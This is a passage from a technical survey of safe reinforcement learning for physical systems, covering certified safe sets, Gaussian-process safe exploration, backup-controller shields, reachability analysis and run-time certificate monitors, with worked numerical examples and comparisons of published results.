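| Method | The guarantee covers | What it assumes | Data in a typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | Every state outside a small ball | A valid L and exact measurements | A few thousand samples |
| Salamati and colleagues | Every state, with stated confidence | A valid L and random samples from everywhere | 6 million states, 400 runs from each |
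| Wooding and colleagues | Every state | A complete list of terms and no noise | 5 to 7 measured states |
| SCORE | Every state outside an inner region, with stated confidence | Known dynamics and searches that find the highest peak | No count given |
| Fresh-sample test | A random state | Independent new samples | 3,000 samples for a limit of 0.1% |
| Boffi and colleagues | A random trajectory | The same controller and starting distribution | 50,000 trajectories |
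| Rickard and colleagues | A random trajectory of fixed length | The same controller and starting distribution | 1,000 trajectories |

Proving that a set is forward invariant requires a guarantee that covers every state. A guarantee over random trajectories can still be useful for an agent that runs in short episodes from a fixed starting distribution, but a 1% risk of failure per episode allows about ten failures in a thousand episodes.

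### Collecting the samples safely

Most of these methods need data from states that a careful agent would avoid. Salamati and colleagues require a sampling distribution that gives positive probability to every ball, however small, in a state space that includes the unsafe states. For the factory robot, that means starting some runs in contact with the press. Wang and Jungers learn the size of their set by watching trajectories leave the permitted region. A simulator removes the danger, but someone then has to bound the simulator's error, as with any other model.

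A short trajectory under a trusted controller would be much safer to collect, and in principle it is enough for Wooding and colleagues' method. But the safest trajectories are also the least informative. Near a pendulum's rest point, sin x₁ and x₁ are almost equal, so a tiny measurement error could make the program fit the motion with the wrong term.

Sampling only in a region already known to be safe avoids the danger, but a purely statistical guarantee then covers only that region. A Lipschitz bound extends the guarantee slightly beyond it. In the one-dimensional example, the measurement at 0.55 proved that V falls as far out as 0.74, where the system had not yet been. If the states closer to the rest point are already certified, the next measurement can safely be at 0.7, and the one after that can be further out. An agent can enlarge its safe set in this way while it learns. Instead of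 a fixed Lipschitz bound, it often uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point.

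## Enlarging the safe set while the dynamics are being learned

Take the system x′ = −x + x³ once more, but write it as x′ = −x + θx³ and suppose the engineers don't know that θ is 1. With V = x²,

V′ = −2x²(1 − θx²)

so V falls wherever 0 < |x| < 1/√θ. If the engineers know only that θ is at most 2, they can certify every state with |x| < 0.71. If measurements later show that θ is at most 1.2, they can certify |x| < 0.91. Both sets are valid, because θ really is below both bounds, and both lie inside the true region |x| < 1. The agent can therefore work in the first set while it collects the data that certify the second.

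Measurements at larger |x| determine θ more precisely. Suppose each measurement of x′ is off by at most 0.03. Since the unknown term is θx³, a measurement at x determines θ to within 0.03/x³. At x = 0.3 that is ±1.1, which may not narrow the range the engineers already had for θ. At x = 0.7, near the edge of the first set, it is ±0.09, and the upper bound on θ drops to 1.18 at worst. Another measurement at 0.9 lowers the bound to 1.08 and extends the certified set to |x| < 0.96. With errors of this size, the set may stop growing at about |x| < 0.97.

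### A model with error bounds everywhere

Here the engineers know everything about the dynamics except one number. More often they have a rough model of the machine and don't know the form of the model's errors. A Gaussian process can represent the error as an unknown function, with a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ at each point. A formula called the *kernel* sets how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. Suppose σ is 1 everywhere before any data arrive, and the engineers take one measurement with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. At the measured point, σ falls to about 0.1. At a point whose correlation with it is 0.8, σ falls only to about 0.6, and where the correlation is zero, σ stays at 1.

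A *calibrated model* is one whose error bounds contain the true dynamics everywhere, with a stated probability. If f(x, u) is the next state after action u in state x, this means that

|f(x, u) − μ_n(x, u)| ≤ β_n σ_n(x, u)

for all states, all actions and every number of measurements n at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The multiplier β_n says how many standard deviations the bounds must allow for.

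### Six steps from a safe seed

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use these bounds to enlarge a region of attraction and improve the policy at the same time. They assume that the engineers already have a Lyapunov function v. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. The engineers supply a *safe seed*, which here is a policy that brings the system back to rest from every state in some small set. They can design it with the rough model, since most models are accurate near the rest point and get worse further out.
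2. The Gaussian process gives an interval for the value of v after the next step. If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, the interval is v(μ_n) ± L_v β_n σ_n. The algorithm keeps only the part that agrees with all earlier intervals, so an action that has passed a test can't fail it later.
3. The algorithm checks a grid of states. At each one, the upper end of the interval for the policy's action must be below v(x) − L_Δ τ. Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L_Δ limits how quickly the change in v can vary between states.
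4. It chooses the policy and the level c that give the largest level set v ≤ c in which every grid point passes.
5. It lists the state-action pairs whose next state certainly lies in that level set, picks the one with the widest interval, and drives the system there with the current policy as a backup controller.
6. It measures the next state, updates the Gaussian process and returns to step 2.

Suppose that v is 0.50 at some grid point and the model predicts 0.44 after the next step, give or take 0.05. The upper end, 0.49, is below 0.50, so v certainly falls at that point. But if the grid margin L_Δ τ is 0.02, the upper end must be below 0.48, so the point fails. If further measurements halve the uncertainty, the upper end falls to 0.465 and the point passes.

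The policy has to lower v at every step, but the agent may experiment with actions that raise v up to the certified level, because the policy can bring the system back from anywhere in the set. If v is 0.3 and the certified level is 0.5, for example, the agent may try an action that raises v as far as 0.5. This lets the agent learn about actions that its policy would never choose.

States close to the rest point would fail the stricter test because v can barely decrease any further there. The algorithm counts the states in the seed as passing from the start, so their safety depends on the engineers' knowledge rather than the agent's data.

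### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 4 of the 2017 paper covers an idealised version of the algorithm that solves step 4 exactly. It makes these assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the current state and action, with no randomness. The agent observes the whole state, and its measurement noise is bounded or at least has no heavier tails than a normal distribution.
- The rough model, its error and all permitted policies are Lipschitz continuous, with known constants.
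- The model's error has a norm of at most B, a number known in advance. The norm measures how complicated a function is relative to a chosen differentiable kernel, so a sharp spike between two measurements would have a large norm.
- The multiplier is β_n = B + 4s√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where s is the noise level and γ_n is the most information that the measurements could give about the error.
- The engineers supply a safe seed and a Lyapunov function whose slope is zero only at the rest point.
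- The grid margin from step 3 is in force. The agent always measures the most uncertain safe pair on a finite list of states and actions, and it can reach any state in the certified set to do so.

With probability at least 1 − δ, three guarantees then all hold. Every level set the algorithm certifies lies inside the true region of attraction of its current policy. No experiment takes the system out of that region. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm has found every safe pair that an ideal learner would find, without accepting any unsafe ones. This ideal learner starts from the same seed and is given the value of v after the next step to within ε, but only for pairs it has already found safe.

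The number of measurements needed for the third result is the smallest n for which

n / (β_n² γ_n) ≥ C q (N + 1) / (L_v² ε²)

where q is the number of state variables, N is the number of pairs on the list that the ideal learner could find safe, and C depends on the noise. Halving ε makes the right-hand side four times as large. Since β_n and γ_n also grow with n, the agent needs more than four times as many measurements.

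The first two results apply from the first measurement onwards. An agent with ten measurements has the same guarantee as one with ten thousand, though in a smaller safe set. Turner and colleagues' convergence theorem for AUP, by contrast, applies only in the limit of infinite training.

Even with the third result, the agent may not find the whole region of attraction, because it can certify only level sets of the v that the engineers chose. For the two copies of x′ = −x + x³, a learner with v = x² + y² will never certify more than 79% of the true region, however much data it collects. The agent also never finds out that a second region is safe if every route there passes through states that it can't certify.

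### When the seed is too small or the bounds are wrong

The θ example shows why the seed has to be large enough. If the engineers knew only that θ was at most 300, their first certified set would be |x| < 0.058. The term θx³ is so small there that a measurement at the edge might only show that θ is at most 313, which is no improvement. If the sensor's error stays the same, the agent remains safe but its certified set never grows.

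Bad calibration is more dangerous. Suppose the engineers believe the sensor is accurate to 0.03 when its error can reach 0.1. At x = 0.7 they might then measure a θ of 0.71, conclude that θ is at most 0.80, and certify |x| < 1.12. The system runs off to infinity from any starting state between 1 and 1.12, even though the algorithm has followed every step correctly.

With a Gaussian process, this risk comes mostly from the kernel and B. Measurements that disagree badly enough with the model can show that B is too small, but no measurements can confirm that it is large enough, because the error might spike where nobody has measured.

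### The pendulum experiment

The optimisation in step 4 is intractable in general, so Berkenkamp and colleagues ran a version that first improves the policy by gradient descent and then finds the largest certified level for that policy. If the certified region shrinks, the agent can go back to the previous policy. The safety argument still holds for this version, but full exploration is no longer guaranteed.

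They tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The motor is weak, so the pendulum is bound to fall once it tilts past a certain angle. The rough model had too low a mass and no friction, and the policy designed with it pushed too weakly to be safe outside a small region. The algorithm then trained a neural network as the new policy, using the estimated future cost as v. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 measurements the new policy performed much better than the first. The certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one.

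The theorem doesn't fully cover this success. Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical β_n too conservative and fixed it at 2, which gives a high-probability bound for each state separately but not for all states jointly. A normally distributed value falls within two standard deviations of its mean 95.5% of the time. If the errors at 100 states were independent, all 100 would be within their bounds only 1% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, so the joint probability for the pendulum should be much higher, but the theorem doesn't give a value for it.

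The theoretical multiplier can be large. An earlier version, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016), works in continuous time with a fixed policy and uses a multiplier of √(2B + 300 γ_n log³(n/δ)). For 50 measurements and a 5% chance of failure, this is more than 300 even if γ_n is only 1, which makes the bounds so wide that they would certify almost nothing beyond the seed.

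The 2016 method is otherwise simpler. V′ depends linearly on the unknown part of the dynamics, so a Gaussian process for that part also gives a Gaussian process for V′. The algorithm raises c as long as the upper bound on V′ stays below a small negative margin at every grid point, then takes a measurement at the most uncertain state in the set. This method only reveals an existing region of attraction, whereas in the 2017 version the agent also changes its policy, which can enlarge the true region.

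### A new Lyapunov function in every round

Both versions keep the Lyapunov function they start with. *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (Devonport, Yin and Arcak, 2020) removes this restriction by using a polynomial kernel. The model's prediction and variance are then polynomials too, so sum-of-squares programming can search for a new policy and a new Lyapunov function after each round of data. Sum-of-squares programming also proves the Lyapunov condition for all states at once, without a grid.

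To collect data, the agent solves a small quadratic program at each moment. Among the actions that keep V from rising under any error within the bounds, it picks the one that increases the model's uncertainty at the current state fastest. This sends the system towards states it hasn't visited.

The test was again a simulated pendulum, with a motor that can't bring it back from a tilt of more than 30 degrees. A linear model with generous error bounds was enough to certify recovery from rest at tilts of up to about 4.5 degrees. The agent then made one exploratory run from a tilt of 3 degrees, and the data from it extended the certified range to 16.5 degrees. In a second run, from 14 degrees, the agent steered away from states it had already visited and briefly reversed direction twice, which gave it more time to explore before the pendulum settled.

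This method computes its first policy from the rough model and the initial error bounds, so it doesn't need a safe policy in advance. But the first policy is safe only if those bounds are right. Devonport and colleagues also assume that a constant multiplier, set to 3 in the experiment, can replace the theoretical one. Finally, a polynomial has to approximate the unknown dynamics well, which rules out sudden jumps such as those in a collision.

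### Barriers on a quadrotor

Using a barrier instead of a Lyapunov function as the certificate often gives a larger safe set. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt, 2017) compares the two on a small polynomial system. Both certificates are quadratic, but the barrier's set has about 65% more area.

Their algorithm resembles the one for regions of attraction. The agent heads for the most uncertain state in its certified set while a safety filter corrects its actions. The filter uses the control barrier condition with the worst error that the Gaussian process allows:

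∇h · (f + gu + μ) − k|∇h|σ ≥ −αh

Here f + gu is the rough model, μ is the learned correction and k is the multiplier. After each measurement the algorithm searches for a larger set that meets this condition, and it stops when the set no longer grows. As with the Lipschitz bounds on sampled states, the algorithm has to check states densely only where the margin is small.

In the simulation, the quadrotor weighed 1.4 times as much as the model assumed, and an unknown wind pushed it with a tenth of the force of gravity. It had to fly up and down inside an ellipsoid as fast as it safely could. The barrier contained a term μ_z·v_z², where v_z is the vertical speed, so a smaller μ_z allows faster flight. μ_z fell from 6.3 to 0.6, which raised the permitted speed at the centre of the ellipsoid from 0.40 to 1.29. The quadrotor stayed in the certified region throughout.

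The checks were densest near the top and bottom of the ellipsoid and for downward speeds. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the propellers can't push downwards, so the quadrotor has fewer ways to correct an error. They take k from the normal distribution, using 2 for 95.5% confidence and 3 for 99.7%. These confidence levels apply to a single prediction, so here too they don't carry over to all states at once.

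### Safety without an accurate estimate

In all these methods, the set grows because the model becomes more accurate. Adaptive control, by contrast, can keep a system safe even if its estimates never become accurate. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor and Ames, 2019) considers dynamics of a known form with unknown parameters, such as the friction on a car. The controller adjusts its estimates in whatever direction protects the safe set, whether or not that brings them closer to the true values.

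One of their examples can show how this works. Let x′ = θ + u, where θ is an unknown constant push, and let the safe set be |x| ≤ 1. The controller cancels its estimate of the push by choosing u = −θ̂, and it changes the estimate at the rate 2Γx, so θ̂ rises whenever the system is to the right of centre. If e = θ − θ̂ is the error, then x′ = e and e′ = −2Γx. It follows that the quantity

1 − x² − e²/(2Γ)

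never changes, since its rate of change is −2xe + 2xe = 0. If it is zero or more at the start, x² can never exceed 1.

For a system that starts at x = 0 with an estimation error of at most 2, a gain of Γ = 2 is enough to keep it in the safe set, even if the estimate never converges. In the worst case, x swings between −1 and 1 forever while the estimation error swings between −2 and 2. With Γ = 8, x would stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

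The general theorem similarly requires the system to start strictly inside the safe set, with a parameter error of at most a known bound c and a gain of at least c²/(2h), where h is the barrier's value at the start. So adaptive control also needs prior knowledge. If the initial error in the example were 3 instead of 2, the system with Γ = 2 would swing out to 1.5.

It also needs a stricter filter. An ordinary control barrier function lets h fall slowly, as when the robot at x = 0.9 could still move outwards at 0.106. The adaptive version does not let h fall at all according to the current estimate, so that robot could not move outwards. Taylor and Ames prove that with the ordinary rule, the system x′ = θ + u settles into a cycle that repeatedly leaves the safe set.

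A barrier that is flat except near the edge of the safe set makes the filter less restrictive in practice, because it has no effect elsewhere. In a simulated test of this barrier, a car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. It kept that distance even though its initial friction estimates were ten times too high.

Adaptive barriers would suit an agent whose engineers know the form of the dynamics and can bound the parameter error at the start. They are less useful for an agent that needs room to explore, because the safe set in these examples stays the same size however long the agent learns.

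### Learning without resets

The 2017 theorem assumes that the agent can drive to the state it wants to measure, but an agent that is still learning the dynamics may not know how to get there. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) avoid this assumption in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Their agent considers all the dynamics that its error bounds still allow. A plan must respect the safety limits and end in a known safe set under every one of them. Under at least one of them, it must also pass through a state where the model is uncertain.

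The agent learns something from any such plan. If the real system follows the predicted path, the agent measures the uncertain state. If the system strays further from the path than small model errors could explain, the model was wrong somewhere along the way, and the agent has collected data there. The agent replans as soon as it has new measurements, so it always has a safe way back but seldom has to take it.

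The assumptions include a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, bounded noise, Lipschitz continuity, and limits on how fast the potential information grows. The safe seed is a set of states within which a known controller keeps the system under any of the allowed dynamics. The agent must also be able to get from any state in this set to any other within a fixed time. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays within its limits at every step of one continuous run, and exploration ends after a finite time. If the dynamics inside the safe set are already known accurately, the agent also finds a plan close to the best one over a fixed horizon.

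A robot on a factory floor needs this kind of guarantee, because a press it breaks won't be restored before the next episode. All the tests were simulations with at most six state variables. A drone followed a heart-shaped path through aerodynamic disturbances and a car raced around a track, with ten runs of each. Prajapat and colleagues measured how far each agent fell behind one that knew the dynamics from the start. Their agent's shortfall was about a tenth of the shortfall of either an agent that didn't learn or one that explored before starting its task. For the car, planning each control sequence took about 32 milliseconds. The planner used a finite sample of the allowed dynamics because it could not check them all.

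They also prove that no algorithm can learn cheaply in every case. For dynamics of limited smoothness, modelled with a *Matérn* kernel, the number of measurements needed to get within ε of the best reward is at least of the order

(1/ε²) · (B/ε)^(q/ν)

where q is the number of state variables and ν sets the smoothness. With B/ε = 10 and ν = 2.5, the second factor is about 250 for 6 state variables and 63,000 for 12. For the very smooth functions of the *squared exponential* kernel, the bound grows much more slowly as ε shrinks.

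### Sampled models and a race car

Vignola and colleagues also sample the dynamics, and they prove that their agent is safe if it draws enough samples. The agent draws possible dynamics from a Gaussian process before it begins. In each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a slightly reduced budget under every sample. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics, and the reduction in the budget covers the remaining difference. The proof can require a very large number of samples, though far fewer were enough in practice. As data come in, the agent trims each sample to fit the latest error bounds.

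Here the agent must choose a policy that is expected to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, whereas many other algorithms encourage exploration with a reward bonus that needs careful tuning. If the most rewarding policy already meets this requirement, the requirement has no effect. When no safe policy can meet it any longer, the agent has learned enough and stops exploring.

The safe seed is a policy that stays below budget, with some margin, under all the dynamics the prior model allows. The proof bounds only the expected cost of each episode and assumes that somebody resets the system after each one.

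Vignola and colleagues tested the method with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. Over five runs of each, the agent met the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. An agent that checked its policy only against the model's average prediction exceeded the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, the method also found a good policy sooner than an agent that spent its first three or five episodes purely exploring.

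They then tested a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. The car received 60 commands a second, and delays in its steering and sensors made it hard to predict. Its observations had 45 dimensions because they included several past measurements. For this experiment, they replaced the Gaussian process with an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same task, and used the networks' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They calibrated the ensemble on recorded drives before the car started to learn. Over three runs, the car earned more reward than its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout, while a version that used only the ensemble's average incurred higher costs.

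The theorem covers Gaussian processes, so it doesn't apply to the car. Networks trained on the same recorded drives can agree and all be wrong in a situation the drives didn't include. The cost in this experiment was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres, so even a valid guarantee on its expected value would have allowed an occasional crash.

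## Replacing uncertified actions with a backup controller

A certified safe set can be too small to work in. If the engineers have proved only that the factory robot is safe while standing still away from the press, a robot that never leaves that set will never deliver anything. But it can leave safely as long as it can always get back. A *backup controller* is a simple, trusted controller that brings it back. A filter can then accept any action after which the backup controller could still return the robot to the certified set.

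### Recoverable states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) calls a state *recoverable* if the backup controller brings the system from there into a known invariant set within N steps, without passing through an unsafe state. Before each action, a filter simulates the agent's proposed action and then up to N steps of the backup controller. If the simulation ends in the invariant set, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup controller chooses the action, and the agent can propose another at the next step.

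Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the press and moving towards it at 2 metres per second. Each step lasts one second, and the backup controller brakes at full strength, slowing the robot by 1 metre per second each second. If the agent coasts for one step, the robot will be 1 metre from the press and will need 2 metres to stop, so the filter rejects the action. If the agent brakes at half strength, the robot will be 1.25 metres away and will need 1.125 metres to stop, so the filter accepts. Stopping would take another 1.5 seconds, so N has to be at least 2 for the filter to accept this safe action.

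We can prove by induction that the robot stays safe. The robot starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable. Suppose its current state is recoverable. If the filter accepts the agent's action, the next state is recoverable because the filter has just checked it. If the filter rejects the action, the backup controller takes one step along a safe route to the invariant set, and the next state is recoverable because the rest of that route is still available. So every state the robot reaches is recoverable, and therefore safe.

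As with the control barrier filter, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent chose its action, because the filter tests the state the action leads to. The policy can therefore change after every step without a new proof, and a bad policy causes more interventions but no accidents.

Engineers only need to prove that the backup controller keeps the system inside the invariant set once it is there. The part that brings the system back to the set can be anything, even another learned policy, because the filter checks each time whether it works. If a check takes too long, the filter can reject the action.

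### Adding up the risk

Bastani assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and contain no randomness. With random disturbances or a learned model, the filter can only require that recovery succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε_t at step t. The induction can then fail at any step, and the chance that it ever fails is at most the sum

ε_0 + ε_1 + … + ε_T

whether or not the failures are independent. At 10⁻⁵ per step, the total over 2,000 steps is 2%. Over the 80,000 random moves of AUP's grid-world training it would be 80%, which is hardly a guarantee. A tolerance that shrinks in proportion to 1/t² keeps the total below a fixed limit however long the agent runs, but the filter then has to rule out ever rarer events.

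### A shield for unknown dynamics

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, replace the exact simulation with a Gaussian process that the agent fits to its own experience. Their filter, which they call a shield, works as follows:

1. It predicts the state after the agent's proposed action, with an uncertainty that covers sensor noise, disturbances and lack of data.
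2. It passes this uncertain state through the backup controller and the model up to N times. The exact distribution of the result has no usable formula, so at each step the shield substitutes a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.
3. It draws an ellipsoid around each prediction, by default 3.82 standard deviations wide, for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.
4. It tests whether every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and clear of obstacles, and whether the last one lies entirely inside the invariant set.
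5. If every test passes, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

In one of their tasks, a pole on a cart must stay within 0.2095 radians of upright. If the shield predicts a tilt of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the ellipsoid reaches 0.15 + 3.82 × 0.01 ≈ 0.188, and the action is allowed. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it reaches 0.226, and the backup controller takes over.

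The ellipsoids take much less computing than random simulation. To establish a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence by simulation, the shield would need about 46,000 successful recoveries before every action. On the pole task with N = 20, simulating 5,000 took 36 seconds. The ellipsoids took 1.7 seconds, which is still a long time for a robot in motion.

The safety theorem makes these assumptions:

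- The engineers supply a linear backup controller and a set that it never leaves under any permitted disturbance. The set contains no unsafe states, and the agent starts in it.
- The dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, the disturbances have known bounds, and the sensor noise has a known size.
- The Gaussian process is calibrated, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The predicted states are so close to normally distributed that skewness and similar departures don't matter.

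The first assumption requires knowing much of what the agent is supposed to learn. For most of the tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup controller from the simulator's equations, which were not available to the agent. On a real machine, engineers would need a rough model with error bounds.

The last assumption is doubtful for some of the tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it by drawing 5,000 samples at each step. Most predictions for the pole passed, but those for the obstacle-avoidance tasks failed at every step from the 12th to the 20th. Passing such a test is also weak evidence for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, because an event that rare would usually not appear in 5,000 samples.

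The ellipsoids are also smaller than the proof requires. The proof depends on each one containing 99.99% of the possible states. Under a normal distribution, a radius of 3.82 standard deviations gives about that coverage for a single variable, but only 99.4% for the pole's four variables. The chance of crossing any one straight limit at a given step is still below 10⁻⁴, so the practical risk is much lower than 0.6%. However, the proof doesn't establish the published safety bounds.

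### What the shield achieved

Goodall and Belardinelli ran their method five times on each of ten simulated tasks. They compared it with Bastani's shield and a later refinement of it, both of which knew the exact dynamics and faced no noise. They also compared it with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, two algorithms that only limit the expected cost and had neither a model nor a backup controller. The table gives the average return at the end of training, with the measured probability of staying safe in brackets:

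| Task | Shield with learned model | Better of the two exact-model shields | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Published bound for the learned-model shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, balancing | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) | 98% |
| Pole, moving the cart | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) | 98% |
| Car in a valley | 91.3 (100%) | 85.1 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) | 90% |
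| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 (100%) | 32.7 (100%) | 32.5 (100%) | 32.9 (100%) | 98% |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) | 98% |
| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 (100%) | 4.3 (100%) | 8.6 (90%) | 33.4 (15%) | 98% |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 (100%) | 11.3 (100%) | 8.6 (92%) | 33.4 (0%) | 98% |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 (100%) | 22.8 (100%) | 22.9 (97%) | 22.9 (0%) | 99% |
| Road in two dimensions | 23.9 (100%) | 24.0 (100%) | 24.0 (97%) | 24.1 (7%) | 99% |
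| Hopper | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) | 90% |

The learned-model shield matched or beat the exact-model shields on seven tasks, though with five runs each, many of the differences are too small to distinguish from random variation. On the pole task that rewards moving the cart, safety greatly reduced the return, to about a fifth of CPO's. The learned policies were still unsafe without the shield at the end of training, so the shield has to stay on after deployment.

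Goodall and Belardinelli report perfect safety only at the end of training, with temporary violations early on, while the model was still poorly calibrated. A shortage of data alone shouldn't cause violations, because with wide enough error bounds every proposed action would fail the test and the backup controller would keep the system in its invariant set. So the violations suggest that the early model was overconfident. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, Goodall and Belardinelli used a fixed multiplier in place of the theoretical one, and they tuned the kernel to the data the agent had collected. An AUP agent with this shield would be least protected at the start, when its impact penalty is also least reliable.

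An overconfident model can also mislead the policy and the shield together. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail along with the planner if both rely on the same corrupted camera stream or map. Goodall and Belardinelli's agent improves its policy on short runs simulated with the same Gaussian process that the shield uses. If the model wrongly predicts that a shortcut is safe and high-reward, the policy learns to take it and the shield allows it. The proof covers any policy only if the error bounds hold in every state the policy might reach.

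The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables and three motors. It earns 1 point per step for staying upright and a bonus for moving forward. The invariant set was so small that the shield judged nearly every state unrecoverable and intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The robot earned its 1,000 points by staying upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli enlarged the set in stages and tested each version with 256 simulated runs. This did not prove that the set was invariant, because 256 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1.2%.

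### When the filter intervenes too often

A poor backup controller can cause needless interventions, and so can checking only one step ahead. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, show this with a simulated robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through, faster than the robot can move, and the backup controller moves the robot into a side pocket to avoid it. Bastani's filter left the robot's own controller in charge for 55.3% of the steps, and a control barrier function built from the same backup controller did so for 28.8%. With either filter, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal.

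A third filter, *gatekeeper*, looks for the longest time the robot can follow its own controller before it must switch to the backup. It can accept a stretch with no way back in the middle, as long as the whole stretch is safe and there is a way back at the end. With *gatekeeper*, the robot followed its own controller for 87.5% of the steps and reached the goal.

gatekeeper is harder to use with an agent that is still learning. It has to predict the policy's behaviour over several seconds, and that prediction fails if the policy changes or takes a random exploratory action in the meantime. Bastani's filter needs to know only the next action.

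### Computing the safe set and the backup together

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) computes a backup controller along with the safe set, so it doesn't need one in advance. It treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance chosen to push the system into an unsafe state. The *safety function* M(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts at x and both sides play optimally.

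For the robot and the press, the margin is the distance between them. Suppose the floor may be slippery, so that full braking slows the robot by anything from 0.5 to 1 metre per second each second. If the robot is moving towards the press at speed v, its worst-case stopping distance is v²/(2 × 0.5) = v², so at distance D from the press, M = D − v². At a speed of 2 metres per second and a distance of 3 metres, M is −1, so the robot might not stop in time. At the same speed and a distance of 5 metres, M is 1.

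The agent may do anything while M is positive. When M reaches zero, the filter applies the action that raises M fastest under the worst disturbance. The states where M is zero or more form the largest set that any controller could keep safe under the assumed bounds, so a weak backup controller doesn't restrict the agent unnecessarily. The drawback is that computing M usually means solving an equation on a grid, which grows rapidly with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and the Hopper's eleven would need 10²².

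Fisac and colleagues tested this on a real quadrotor learning to fly up and down, using a model that included only its height and vertical speed. They set the bound on unmodelled accelerations in advance, at 1.5 metres per second squared. The policy started with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor immediately fell, and the filter stopped the fall with full thrust. The policy could make the quadrotor climb after about 40 seconds and roughly follow its target path after 60 seconds, and the quadrotor never crashed during the test.

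When they replaced the fixed bound with one learned from ten seconds of flight, the model was overconfident and the computed safe set was too large. To guard against this, their filter keeps calculating the probability, given the latest measurements, that the true disturbance at the current state lies within the assumed bounds. If the probability falls too low, the filter applies the safe action even though M is positive. This kept the quadrotor away from the floor until 20 seconds of data gave a better model.

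In another test, a fan created a disturbance that the model didn't account for. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the confidence check, but stayed out of the disturbed air with it. The check gives only a local guarantee because it covers only the current state. A stronger guarantee needs correct bounds at every state on some level M = α, with α between zero and its current value, because the safe controller can then stop the system from crossing that level. But calculating the probability that the bounds are correct at all those states is too slow for many robots.

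Neural networks can replace the grid. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng (2026) learned accurate safety functions for problems with up to 80 dimensions, and a filter learned this way kept a small physical car from colliding. But Jang and Xiao (2026) point out in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that a learned safety function can err in either direction, so some unsafe states may look safe. They train their network under a constraint designed to make its safe set grow towards the true one from the inside.

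### Checking a certificate near the current state

A neural barrier can be too large to verify before the system runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the barrier during the run, and only around the states that the system could reach next. The monitor doesn't need access to the policy. It uses a model of the system and the limits on its actions to enclose every state the system could reach within a lookahead period. If this region includes an unsafe state, the monitor tests the barrier conditions on the reachable part of the boundary and triggers a fail-safe if they don't hold.

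The guarantee holds only if each check finishes in time and covers enough time ahead. Suppose the monitor reads the state every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe needs 2 seconds to work. Each check must finish within 0.1 seconds and cover the 2.2 seconds after the reading, because the result can take 0.1 seconds to arrive, must stay valid for another 0.1 until the next result, and must leave 2 seconds for the fail-safe to work.

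The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables. For a barrier with eight layers of 16 neurons, full verification hadn't finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, but the proof requires every check to finish in time. It raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead, and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. A longer lookahead encloses many states that the satellite would never visit. An alarm therefore means that the barrier fails somewhere in the enclosed region, but the satellite may not have been in danger.

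*Towards Safe World Models* stresses that run-time protection needs, besides an alarm, a backup controller and a rule for switching to it. Henzinger and colleagues leave the fail-safe to engineers and acknowledge that it may act too late if the system is already close to the edge of the safe set. Bastani's filter avoids this problem by testing the backup controller before every action, while there is still time to use it.

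## Learning the penalty's estimates inside the certified set

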